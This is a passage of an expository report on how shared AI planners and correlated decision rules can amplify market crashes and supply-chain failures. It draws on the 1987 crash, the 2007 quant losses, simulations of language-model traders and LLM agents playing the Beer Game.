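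One fund can do this without moving the market, but the firm that devised the strategy, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, and its imitators had many clients. By October 1987 investors had put $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under such rules, according to a member of the official inquiry's staff in *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (stories.finance). If all of them had used the rule in the example, a 10 percent fall would have made them sell $12 billion to $18 billion of shares at about the same time.

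Sales on that scale lower prices, and under the rule, lower prices trigger more sales. If prices fall 10 percent and each round of selling causes a further fall half as large as the last, the total fall is 20 percent. If each further fall is four-fifths as large as the last, the total is 50 percent.

The decline of October 1987 began with ordinary bad news. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, said the initial triggers were an unexpectedly large trade deficit, which raised interest rates, and a tax proposal that hurt the shares of takeover targets. Portfolio insurers then began what the task force called "mechanical, price-insensitive selling." The Dow Jones index fell 31 percent between the close on October 13 and the close on October 19. It fell 22.6 percent on October 19 alone.

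A few firms did much of the selling on October 19. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market, equivalent to $2.8 billion of shares. Traders who profit from small price differences bought the cheaper futures and sold the shares themselves, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market. According to the magazine Financial History (2018), Wells Fargo sold almost $1.1 billion of shares from a General Motors portfolio that day, in thirteen blocks of 2 million shares each.

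Other investors made matters worse because they could predict what the insurers would do. Hedge funds and some pension funds sold before the insurers' next sales could lower the price, and their selling set off more sales by the insurers. Only about 3 percent of all US shares changed hands over the four trading days, yet the market lost about $1 trillion in value. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity." Each insurer had assumed it would find buyers, which was reasonable as long as the others weren't selling too.

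It is still disputed how much of the crash the insurers caused. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, examined the theory that portfolio insurance and trading between the two markets had sent prices into a downward spiral. Its *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) concluded that a sudden change in investors' perceptions, not interacting trading strategies, had set off the events of October 19. The task force also traced the start of the decline to news, so the two inquiries disagree mainly about how much the insurers' trading rules added to it. The insurers' sales are on record, but nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them.

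### Funds that owned the same shares

The funds that lost money in August 2007 used statistical models to buy shares they expected to do well and bet against an equal value of shares they expected to do badly, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. On Tuesday, August 7, and Wednesday, August 8, many of them lost heavily although the market barely moved. The losses continued on Thursday, and on Friday prices moved most of the way back. Newspapers reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5 and 30 percent since the start of the month.

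*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that the losses most likely began when one large investor had to sell in a hurry. It may have needed cash because of mortgage-market losses unrelated to the shares it sold. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that other funds also owned, and its purchases raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Funds that had built their portfolios by similar methods had the most shares in common with the seller and lost the most.

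Borrowing then spread the losses to other funds. Suppose a fund with $100 million of its investors' money holds $400 million of shares it likes and has bet against $400 million of others. If prices move 2 percent against it on both sides, it loses $16 million. To keep its positions at eight times its remaining $84 million, it has to cut them from $800 million to $672 million. Those trades move prices further against every fund with similar positions. If prices then return to where they started, the fund earns back only about $13 million of the $16 million, because its positions are smaller. Khandani and Lo note that many funds cut their positions during the week and so missed part of Friday's recovery.

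The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said that its funds had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Moves that large should practically never happen if the risk model is right, so the models had evidently left out the chance that other funds would sell the same shares. The models' choices of shares may still have been sound. Khandani and Lo doubted that any particular algorithm had failed, and the quick recovery supports their view.

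Because Khandani and Lo could not see what the funds owned, they simulated a simple strategy that each day bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and bet against the best. It lost heavily in the same week of August 2007 but showed no sign of stress in August 1998, during an earlier financial crisis. Between those dates, far more money had gone into such strategies, profits had shrunk, and funds had borrowed more to keep up their returns. Few managers realized how crowded the field had become.

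Khandani and Lo called their account tentative and told readers to be skeptical. They later tested it with records of actual trades in a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011). They found signs of two bursts of forced selling, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of August 1 and another from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on August 6. They also concluded that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, temporarily withdrew money starting on August 8.

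A good planner could create the same kind of exposure in a buildout. If it sends twenty motor makers to the same supplier for sound reasons, one maker's sudden need to cancel or rush its orders may affect the other nineteen.

### AI traders with good and bad information

Simulations let researchers change who trades in a market, which they cannot do for 1987. Lo later joined a group that ran such simulations with language models. Ross and colleagues began with the test described earlier, which measured how closely seven models' trades correlated after accounting for the gap between price and true value. The 64 scenarios varied that gap, recent price trends, volatility (how much the price swings) and analysts' opinions.

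The more capable two models were on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the more similar these leftover trades tended to be. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging across even a very large group of models could not have brought the variance below about half that of a single model, which is roughly what averaging two independent traders would achieve.

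The result about companies is weaker than the one about capability. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Weak models may also have seemed less alike because their answers were more erratic. The same models appear in many of the 21 pairs, so the pairs amount to fewer than 21 independent observations.

In the second experiment, AI traders bought and sold one imaginary stock over 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. The other participants were a market maker and traders who bought and sold at random. In each run all the AI traders used the same model, and Ross and colleagues varied how many random traders they replaced with AI traders.

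The price followed the true value more closely as the proportion of AI traders grew. When AI made all the trades, the average gap between price and true value was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but placed the smallest orders for a given gap, so it corrected prices most slowly. Acting alike helped here because the traders all pushed the price in the right direction. This was fairly easy because the experiment gave each AI trader an approximate figure for the share's true value.

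Ross and colleagues then gave every trader the same false information. In each round the traders read eight comments, all claiming that the figure for the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling them to trade on a lower one. When AI made all the trades, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. When the comments were mixed and harmless, every AI order moved the price toward the true value. With the false comments, only 68 percent of Gemini's orders did so, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's.

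The size of this error depends partly on the size of the lie. If all traders take 25 percent off a share's value, its price will settle about 25 percent too low. The more useful finding is that each additional AI trader made the price less accurate, because the AI traders read the same comments and made the same mistake, while random traders' mistakes partly cancel.

The study is small, with one simulated share, three models (two of them from Anthropic), and only three to five runs of each market condition. It never put different models in the same market. Ross and colleagues expect that using models from more companies would help little, but their market experiments did not test this.

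If the planners at twenty motor makers all read the same market report, the firms could not judge from a few years of good results how they would do if the report were wrong.

*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) describes a model in which AI traders that interpret market data in similar ways usually make different forecasts but may lose much of that disagreement under stress. The theory supports part of this, but the effects on prices are still hypotheses. If Qiu and Han are right, the correlation between planners measured in ordinary years would understate their correlation in the stressful years that matter most.

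### Shared views and shared reactions

Investors can sell together because they share a view, for example that a company is overpriced, or because they react the same way to an event, as the portfolio insurers did when prices fell. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the independent researcher Kohli (2026) uses a simulation to compare the two cases.

Kohli simulated AI agents that manage money for many individual clients. The agents followed fixed rules and were not language models, but Kohli used measurements of real models, including some by Ross and colleagues, to set how closely the agents' views agreed. The price movements came from 33 years of daily returns for 20 large US companies. In the basic case, the agents managed 5 percent of the market.

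Each agent formed a view of every share, chose a portfolio, and then checked the client's risk every day. Half of the agents sold when recent price swings became too large, and 30 percent cut a client's holdings in half once the portfolio had fallen 15 percent from its peak. Clients also consulted their agents more often after a large price move.

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down the whole market over five days, in the worst 1 percent of cases. This tail loss was about 0.6 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.4 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.2 percent when they managed 15 percent. Kohli also simulated conventional automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates. The AI agents' tail loss was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, so much of the harm came from how quickly and simultaneously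 they acted.

One company accounted for about 80 percent of chatbot use in September 2026, and at that level of concentration all the agents together were equivalent to only about two independent investors. An even split of the market among many AI companies would have raised this only to 3.5. Yet the tail loss did not grow when fewer companies supplied the models. An agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared views crowded clients into and out of particular companies without moving the market much. When Kohli made the agents' views stronger, the largest distortions in single shares grew from 3.9 to 4.9 percent, while the market-wide loss hardly changed.

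Remedies for shared views therefore did little about market-wide selling, and remedies for shared reactions did a lot:

| Change to the agents | Effect on market-wide tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten AI companies with equal shares instead of one dominant company | No measurable change |
| Large random variation added to each agent's views | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A limit on the agents' total daily trading once it becomes heavy | 35% smaller |
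| Different selling thresholds for different agents | 52% smaller |
| Spread trades, trading limit and different thresholds together | 63% smaller |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients and cut the tail loss by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative assumptions. Random variation in the agents' views backfired because it made them trade far more often, which cost clients up to 2.3 percentage points a year.

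The best remedy depended on the selling rule. When every agent sold in response to volatility, giving them different thresholds cut the tail loss by 65 percent, while slower trading cut it by only 19 percent. Most of the volatility came from the market itself, so slower selling couldn't remove the signal that all the agents saw. When every agent sold after large losses, slower trading cut the tail loss by 34 percent because it reduced the price falls that the agents caused. Different thresholds had no clear effect under this rule, since clients with different portfolios already reached their limits at different times.

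Having several AI companies helped protect the market against an error in one company's model, but not against an error in news that all the models received. Kohli gave the agents of a single company a falsely pessimistic view for five days. The market's largest fall was about 1.05 percent if that company served 80 percent of agents, and 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. When the agents of every company received the same false view, the market fell by about 1.2 percent, whether there was one dominant company or ten equal ones.

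Kohli also replayed past crises with AI agents added. If agents had managed 10 percent of the market in 2020, the simulated fall of about 40 percent would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with the combined remedy. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the end, and the final low was slightly higher than without them.

This evidence has large gaps. Kohli had no data on how AI agents trade, because such data do not yet exist at scale. The simulation also leaves out investors who study the agents' habits and might buy when the agents are forced to sell, or sell ahead of them as hedge funds did in 1987. The finding about which kind of sharing matters depends on the assumption that most views are about how one stock compares with another.

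Still, one of Kohli's tests is useful for monitoring an industry. Kohli simulated 240 markets and tried to predict each one's later tail loss from its early years. Each AI company's share predicted nothing, but an index based on the size of the agents' combined trades, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained more than half of the variation in tail loss. In a buildout, the equivalent would be to watch whether firms' orders rise and fall together, instead of only counting their software vendors.

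### What supervisors have seen

Financial supervisors found that the three largest providers supplied 44 percent of the outside AI models used by financial firms in the United Kingdom, up from 18 percent in 2022, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). They also found that about 90 percent of the euro area's significant banks already used AI.

Supervisors mostly warn that herding could happen. Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank (ECB) article, wrote that widespread AI "may harbour the potential for increased herding behaviour." The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the whole EU financial system, warned in a report (ESRB, 2025) that widespread use of similar models can lead to correlated exposures and amplify market reactions. It ranked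 this risk below the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers.

The ECB returned to the subject on November 18, 2026, with Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper drew on surveys and evidence from banks and investment funds and found that firms could face common risks from the same technology even when they use it for different tasks. It called for better data on AI use, stronger oversight of important providers and changes to market safeguards. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which contains the paper, mentions heavy reliance on a few outside providers as an operational risk. This kind of risk is closer to the CrowdStrike outage than to a wrong forecast that many firms share.

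The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the G20 countries, considered other problems more pressing. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that the board's chair wrote to G20 finance ministers in August about cyberattacks, AI companies' high share prices and investors' growing debts. Supervisors may also lack the information to detect herding by AI. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, the Bank for International Settlements' summary of an earlier report from the board, lists regular surveys and reporting by firms among the ways to close gaps in the data.

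Central bank researchers have found mixed results in simulations of herding by AI. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Leonello and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw money from a fund that might fail if too many others withdrew. Investors trained by Q-learning, in which a program learns from the rewards of its past choices, coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund was at risk. Language models held different beliefs, which made them less coordinated and harder to predict. Ross and colleagues would have expected the language models to act more alike, but they studied trading, where each model's best choice depends less directly on what the others do.

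### From shares to factories

The effects of shared reactions carry over to industry fairly directly. In 1987, sales lowered prices, which triggered more sales. The motor makers described earlier, which all order more once lead times pass twelve months, could start a similar spiral, because their orders would lengthen suppliers' queues and raise lead times further. Kohli's results suggest that the firms should spread their orders over time, since those orders cause part of the increase in lead times. If something outside the industry lengthens everyone's lead times, giving the firms different thresholds should help more than spreading orders.

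Kohli's reassuring finding about shared views probably doesn't apply to industrial planning. An investor who favors one share has to sell another, but a motor maker that expects more demand doesn't have to expect less of something else. If a shared forecast of total demand is too high, the whole industry builds too much. The closest case in Kohli's simulation is the false view that reached every AI company's agents, where the number of companies made no difference.

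The biggest difference between trading and industrial planning is how quickly people can undo a mistake. Ross and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion from the value of US shares. In 2007 most of the funds' price losses reversed within a week. An investor who sells too much can buy back the next day, at some cost, and other investors have a reason to buy whatever has become too cheap. A motor maker can sell an unneeded plant, but the plant still adds to the industry's capacity. Firms may also need years to discover the error, while share prices change by the second.

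Slower decisions also have the advantage of leaving time to catch mistakes. On October 19, 1987, portfolio insurers sold billions of dollars of shares within hours, and the exchanges had no time to find buyers. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended trading halts to give them that time. A firm that orders a machine ten months ahead has weeks to question the plan before it signs, and often some time to cancel afterward. The extra time helps only if the firm has a second forecast or can see that its rivals are ordering the same machines.

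Exchanges record every trade, so the task force could reconstruct the crash in about two months. Khandani and Lo had to infer the events of 2007 from prices and simulations because hedge funds keep their holdings secret. Manufacturers' orders are usually just as private, and no exchange records them. A vendor whose planner served most of an industry might be the only company able to see that all its customers were expanding at once.

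## How one planning error reaches every stage of a buildout

When one firm plans badly, the effects usually reach other firms later, through a late delivery or a canceled order, but a mistake in a shared planner can reach all five stages of the running example on the same day. The consequences depend on whether the mistake is a wrong estimate of demand, a wrong technical fact, or a bad rule for reacting to events.

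### Demand, technical facts and reactions

Suppose customers will want 100 units of the final product but the planner forecasts 125. Refiners, component makers, machinery makers, power companies and final plants all build enough capacity for 125. Each firm receives about the orders it expected, because its customers planned from the same forecast. When the final plants start to sell, a fifth of the capacity at every stage stands idle. If the planner had forecast 80, every stage would have had too little capacity, and customers would have gone without 20 units.

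A wrong forecast of growth does the most damage to machinery makers, whose sales depend on how fast their customers expand. Suppose motor makers own 100 winding machines and 5 wear out each year. They need 35 new machines this year if demand is about to grow by 30 percent, but only 10 if it will grow by 5 percent. If growth is 5 percent, a machinery maker that expanded to build 35 a year for the higher forecast has more than three times the capacity it needs. If the motor makers buy all 35 anyway, they need not order any the following year.

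A wrong technical estimate tends to create a bottleneck. Suppose the planner uses a pass rate of 96 percent for component tests, when the true rate is 80 percent. Each component maker starts about 104 components for every 100 it has to deliver, and about 83 pass. All twenty component makers fall short by the same proportion, so the final plants can't make up the shortfall by changing suppliers. The other four stages have the right capacity, but a sixth of it stands idle. The opposite mistake would waste money but wouldn't reduce output, since the component makers would have more capacity than they needed.

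A wrong lead time can affect several stages, because different kinds of firms buy the same equipment. If the planner expects a large transformer to take 12 months but it takes 24, the refineries, power stations and final plants that need one all open a year late. Their late orders also reach the same few manufacturers at once, so the firms compete for delivery slots.

A reaction rule can do harm even when every forecast and estimate is right. Suppose each planner cuts the capacity its firm is building by a fifth whenever the product's price falls 10 percent in a month. The price dips for a few weeks, for reasons unrelated to long-term demand, and all 100 firms cut. The industry can then make only 80 units when customers want 100. If only half of the firms at each stage followed the rule, the industry could make 90. If only the twenty component makers followed it, output would still be 80,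 and the other four stages would each have 20 units of idle capacity.

Planners built on language models may react more uniformly than people do. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave several models the tasks from nine experiments with human participants on ordering, forecasting and other business decisions. The models mostly showed the same average biases as the people but often failed to match how widely people's answers varied. The models were general-purpose, such as GPT-4, and adjusting how randomly they chose their words narrowed the gap.

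### The scarcest stage limits output

A final plant can't replace missing power with extra copper, so the industry's output equals customer demand or the lowest capacity among the five stages, whichever is smaller. If the stages can support 104, 97, 101, 108 and 99 units, and customers want 100, the industry makes 97.

To compare different degrees of sharing, suppose that demand is 100 and that each stage has twenty firms, each trying to build a twentieth of what the stage needs. Each firm's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 percent, so about two firms in three build within 10 percent of their target. Parts are interchangeable, so a stage's capacity is the sum of what its firms build.

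If all 100 errors are independent, they largely cancel within each stage, and the standard deviation of a stage's capacity is 10/√20, or about 2.2 percent. But output depends on whichever of the five stages has the least capacity, and the lowest of five random draws is usually well below average. With demand capping output at 100, the expected shortfall is 1.17 standard deviations, so average output is 97.4. Output falls below 94.8 in one buildout in twenty.

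Now suppose the twenty firms at each stage share one error, but errors are independent across stages. Errors don't cancel within a stage, so each stage's capacity has a standard deviation of 10 percent. The same shortfall of 1.17 standard deviations is now 11.7 units, which brings average output to 88.3. The fifth percentile is 76.8.

If all five stages share one error, they are all too large or all too small by the same proportion. Half the time they are large enough and output is 100. The other half, output falls short by 8 units on average. Average output is therefore 96.0, and the fifth percentile is 83.6.

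The table adds three variations. In the first, the errors of any two firms correlate at 0.3. In the second, firms share an error at only one stage. In the third, parts are not interchangeable, so the industry consists of twenty separate chains with one firm at each stage.

| Errors | Average output | Fifth percentile | Chance of output below 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent at all 100 firms | 97.4 | 94.8 | Almost none |
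| Correlated at 0.3 between all firms | 96.5 | 88.6 | 8% |
| Shared at one stage, independent elsewhere | 94.7 | 83.6 | 16% |
| One shared error per stage | 88.3 | 76.8 | 58% |
| One error common to all stages | 96.0 | 83.6 | 16% |
| Independent, but in twenty separate chains | 88.3 | 85.9 | 88% |

Full sharing does little harm on average because it keeps the stages matched. When the planner overestimates demand, no stage holds the others back, and when it underestimates demand, no stage builds capacity that the others can't use. The industry meets all demand half the time, compared with about 3 percent of the time when the five stages err independently. But all five stages also overbuild by more than 10 percent in about one buildout in six, compared with about one in 10,000 when their errors are independent.

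Sharing a planner within each stage but not between stages is much worse. This could happen if each stage adopted its own specialist vendor, so that all the refiners used one planner and all the power companies another. Average output would be almost 8 units lower with five such planners than with one for the whole industry, even though five would seem more diverse.

The 96.0 in the table applies only when the single planner's mistake is about final demand, which affects every stage equally. If the planner forecasts demand correctly but makes a separate technical mistake at each stage, average output is 88.3, the same as with five unrelated planners. If half the variance comes from the demand forecast and half from separate technical estimates, average output is about 91 and the fifth percentile is about 78.

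One stage whose firms share an error is enough to produce most of the risk. If the twenty power companies share an error and the other 80 firms err independently, the fifth-percentile outcome is the same as when all 100 firms share one error, and the average outcome is lower. A regulator who looked at the industry as a whole could miss this risk, because only a fifth of the firms would be using a common planner.

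With five stages, a fully shared planner needs errors about 12 percent smaller than those of firms whose errors correlate at 0.3 to match their average output, and about 31 percent smaller to match their fifth percentile. The earlier break-even calculation for a single stage gave 42 percent for both. The required improvement is smaller with five stages because the shared planner also keeps the stages matched, which the firms' own planning doesn't do.

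The case for sharing a planner is stronger if firms at the same stage already make similar mistakes. If errors correlate at 0.6 within a stage and 0.3 between stages, average output is about 93 and the fifth percentile is about 82. A shared planner no more accurate than the firms would exceed both figures, provided its errors were about demand.

Interchangeable parts matter as much as independent forecasts. Each of the twenty separate chains is limited by its weakest firm, so average output drops from 97.4 to 88.3 even though every firm plans as well as before. *Risk in Network Economies* (2022) makes the same point about whole economies, where firms can average away shocks better when they can easily substitute one supplier or customer for another. An industry with many specialized parts therefore has more to gain from a common demand forecast.

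The example treats the buildout as a single decision, while real firms would notice some shortages and add capacity. It leaves out reserves, which would improve every row of the table. It also doesn't account for the stages supplying one another, so that a power shortage would delay the component makers as well as the final plants.

### Errors that spread and errors that strike everywhere

For decades, economists have studied how trouble passes from one industry to another, mostly to explain why whole economies have booms and slumps. The traditional view was that small shocks can't be responsible, because independent shocks to n sectors should average out, as independent forecasting errors do, and leave total output fluctuating in proportion to 1/√n.

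*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows when shocks to individual sectors fail to average out across an economy. They average out if no sector supplies the others or if every sector relies equally on all the rest, but not if one sector supplies everyone, because a shock to that sector hits all its customers, however many there are. How unequal the sectors are as suppliers matters more than the number of links between them.

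A sector with few customers also matters if those customers supply many others, because low productivity there can cascade through several steps. The US economy has a few such suppliers. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated from US trade between sectors that dividing the economy into 100 times as many sectors would reduce fluctuations by about half at most, whereas the traditional argument predicts a tenfold reduction.

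During the financial crisis of 2008, the chief executive of Ford asked the US Senate to rescue Ford's rivals, General Motors and Chrysler. The three companies used many of the same suppliers and dealers. He argued that if either rival collapsed, its suppliers' troubles would disrupt Ford's factories within days, or even hours.

In the running example, power is the stage that comes closest to supplying everyone. If a single company generated all the industry's power, its mistakes would reach every firm even if the firms shared no software. *Instabilities in large economies* (2014) argues that most economies do not depend so heavily on one supplier, and that uncorrelated shocks still average out at the traditional rate unless a handful of sectors are this critical.

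This research starts from independent shocks and studies how they spread, so it can't simply be applied to a shared planner, whose error affects the whole industry from the start. *May's Instability in Large Economies* (2019) draws this distinction between global shocks, which affect all firms at once, and local shocks, which cascade from firm to firm. *Hall-Like Transversal Stress and Sandpile Criticality on Real Production Networks* (2026) observes that most of the literature has followed shocks along the links between sectors, and proposes a model that adds a background stress acting on many sectors together.

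The first effects of the 2011 earthquake in Japan were concentrated in electricity generation, but other sectors soon suffered heavily too, according to *Economic Networks* (2022). Firms that depended on the damaged region could at least look for unaffected suppliers elsewhere. But if a shared planning model underestimated the need for copper, a motor maker would find that other refiners were short as well, because they had used the same estimate.

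Errors about demand also tend to have more even effects than errors about technical facts. In simulations based on real trade between sectors, *Propagation of Economic Shocks in Input-Output Networks* (2014) found that shocks to final demand had larger effects on average, spread fairly uniformly across the economy. Shocks that changed how much sectors needed from one another also had mostly large effects, but these varied more from case to case. Similarly, in the worked example, a demand error moves all five stages together, while the harm from a technical error depends on its direction and the stage where it occurs.

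If the planning model overestimates component yields, the error affects twenty component makers at once, then spreads to the machinery makers and power companies that need components for their own expansion. Someone who studied only the links between firms would see the error spread but might blame the component makers' managers for the initial failures.

The two approaches also assume different things about shortages. Acemoglu and colleagues used a standard production formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which a producer short of one input can partly make up for it with labor or other inputs. If the five stages combined in this way with equal weights, a 20 percent shortfall at one stage would reduce output by about 4 percent, compared with 20 percent in the worked example. The worked example is more realistic over a few months, when a plant without power has few ways to compensate. Over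 several years, engineers can redesign products and processes around a shortage, so the loss should shrink.

### The bullwhip effect

Orders can also distort information as they travel between stages. In the bullwhip effect, order swings grow as orders pass from the customer back up a supply chain. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts that Procter & Gamble executives gave it this name after studying orders for Pampers diapers. Babies use diapers at a steady rate, and store sales varied only moderately. Distributors' orders varied more, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied more still. Hewlett-Packard found the same pattern across a printer reseller, its own printer division and the division that made the chips.

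Orders can vary more than sales even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a motor maker forecasts monthly sales as the average of the last twelve months, and keeps three months of forecast sales in stock or on order. One month it sells 12 more motors than usual. The forecast rises by 1, so the stock target rises by 3. The firm orders parts for 15 extra motors, 12 to replace those it sold and 3 to reach the new target. A year later the unusual month drops out of the average, the target falls by 3, and the firm orders parts for 3 fewer motors than usual. The squared deviations in orders, 15² + 3², add up to 1.625 times the 12² in sales, so the variance of orders is 62.5 percent larger than the variance of sales.

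Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, derived the general formula. If the lead time is L periods, the forecast averages the last p periods, and sales in one period don't depend on sales in another, then:

variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The formula gives a minimum, and extra safety stock raises it. Longer lead times make the swings larger, and averaging over a longer period makes them smaller. Chen and colleagues also list causes the formula leaves out. Firms order in large batches, stock up when prices fall, and inflate their orders when they fear a shortage, because they expect suppliers to ration by order size.

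The swings compound when each stage forecasts only from the orders of the stage below. With a three-month lead time and a twelve-month average at each of five stages, variance grows by a factor of 1.625 per stage and is 11.3 times as large at the last. If every stage instead forecasts from final customers' sales, the lead times add up but the factors no longer multiply, and the formula with L = 15 gives 6.6.

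A shared planner could provide this common view, which in the example would remove about two-fifths of the variance at the farthest stage. But Chen and colleagues stress that the bullwhip effect persists even if all stages use the same data, forecasting method and ordering policy, because a firm far from the customer must still plan further ahead. A shared planner also can't prevent an error in the original forecast. It sends the same wrong number to every stage, whereas separate planners might have made the error larger at each step.

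Economists disagree about whether central control always reduces the swings. Qu and Raff (2017), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Inventory Control in Supply Chains and the Bullwhip Effect*, built a model in which the effect is more likely, and larger, when inventory control is centralized. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because sharing sales data is different from centralizing decisions, but it is a reason not to assume that a central planner will solve the problem.

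The effect is also smaller in practice than the formula suggests. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 4,689 public US companies between 1974 and 2008. For about two-thirds of them, purchases from suppliers varied more than sales to customers. The mean increase was 15.8 percent of the variability of demand, and the median was 6.7 percent. Real firms probably smooth their orders in ways that the simple model ignores, and an industry that already does this has less to gain from a shared planner.

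### AI agents in the Beer Game

Researchers have begun to test AI agents in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s that makes the bullwhip effect easy to see. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player orders cases of beer from the next one up the chain. Shipments take about two weeks, the players can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees customer demand. Unsold stock costs 50 cents a case per week, and an unfilled order costs a dollar. In the standard version customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Human players tend to panic when stock runs out, order far too much, and end up with a large surplus.

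Long and colleagues gave all four roles to language models and compared their costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. In the best setup, the agents ran on a small open-weight model from the Qwen family, saw the current week's customer demand, and had spending limits. This setup cost an average of 652 over a 20-week game, compared with 3,207 for the students, which is the 80 percent saving mentioned earlier.

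Most of the student teams did better than that average suggests. Four of the eleven had costs above 4,700, and Long and colleagues had already excluded a twelfth whose cost was 208,920. The median team's cost was 1,735. The best AI setup's cost was about 62 percent lower, and one team came close to matching it with 695.5. Much of the AI's advantage came from avoiding very high costs, which is still valuable to a firm that couldn't survive them.

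Agents running on GPT-4o mini, an older model, had costs more than twice the students' average, while agents on its successor, GPT-5 mini, had costs a third lower than the students' without any extra help. The choice of a single model for all four roles could therefore make the whole chain perform much better or much worse.

Even the better agents' results varied widely between runs. Long and colleagues ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each model, with identical customers and instructions. The Qwen agents' total cost averaged 1,585 but reached 2,847 in the worst run, while GPT-5 mini's averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644. Orders varied little from run to run at the retailer and much more at the distributor and the factory, and the variation grew over the weeks.

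To test whether customers caused the swings, Long and colleagues held demand at exactly 4 cases a week. The retailer's orders still varied from run to run, and the factory's varied more, so the agents had created the swings themselves. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that any random variation in one stage's orders grows by at least a fixed factor at each stage above it. With a stock target of four weeks' sales and a forecast that gives the latest week 10 percent of the weight, the variance nearly doubles at each stage.

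The swings remained about as large when each order was the majority choice among 10 or even 100 answers from the same model. The agents overreacted to unfilled orders and failed to account for beer already on its way, and voting didn't help because all the copies had the same tendencies. In practice, these tendencies acted as a shared reaction rule, although nobody had written one.

Other experiments have found the same weakness. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, had DeepSeek and GPT models play a version of the game in which customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases and followed a known pattern. Order swings still grew significantly along the chain, including with reasoning models such as GPT-5. A simple fixed rule that adjusted stock to recent sales showed no significant bullwhip effect there. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*,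 found that GPT-4.1 and a small Gemini model overcame common human biases when deciding how much to stock for a single sales period, but did poorly at avoiding the bullwhip effect. Testing a planner on one firm's decisions therefore reveals little about how it will behave in a chain.

Sharing information between stages helped, though not always. When Long and colleagues told every agent the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 percent, but more advanced models did worse with the additions than with current demand alone. Information about stock levels and shipments on the way gave little benefit and often made the swings worse. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that sharing stock levels and unfilled orders reduced order variance in all four setups. The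 two games used different models and demand patterns, so it is unclear which result would hold in a real supply chain.

The strongest evidence for shared planning comes from an experiment in which Long and colleagues trained the Qwen model on the game with randomly generated demand, rewarding it for lower costs. In one version, a single model learned from the experience of all four roles, and separate copies of it then ran each role with only that role's information. Its average cost in the 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952, the cost of its worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353, and the variation between runs halved. Four models trained separately, each on its own role's costs, did worse than the model with no extra training.

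In this experiment the chain gained because one model had learned how its decisions at each stage affected the others, while four specialized models, each good at its own job, did not coordinate. The comparison is imperfect because each specialized model also learned from only a quarter of the experience. But the result fits the worked example, where stages that plan separately waste capacity on one another's mistakes.

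The game tests reactions, but a buildout also depends on forecasts. The players decide how much beer to order each week, not how large a brewery to build. The factory has unlimited supply, and players can correct a bad order within a few weeks. Because no agent has to estimate demand three years ahead, the experiment cannot test what happens when a shared forecast is wrong at all four stages. It shows that a shared planner can prevent one kind of failure, but it provides no evidence about the 16 percent chance, in the worked example, that a common error leaves output below 90.

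Limits on orders worked well for such a simple measure. In the 20-week game, a fixed budget cut costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3 percent for the Qwen model, whose costs were already low. In the longer game, a budget of twice total customer demand cut the Qwen model's average cost by 22 percent and the cost of its worst run by 45 percent. Adding the limit to the jointly trained model brought only small further gains.

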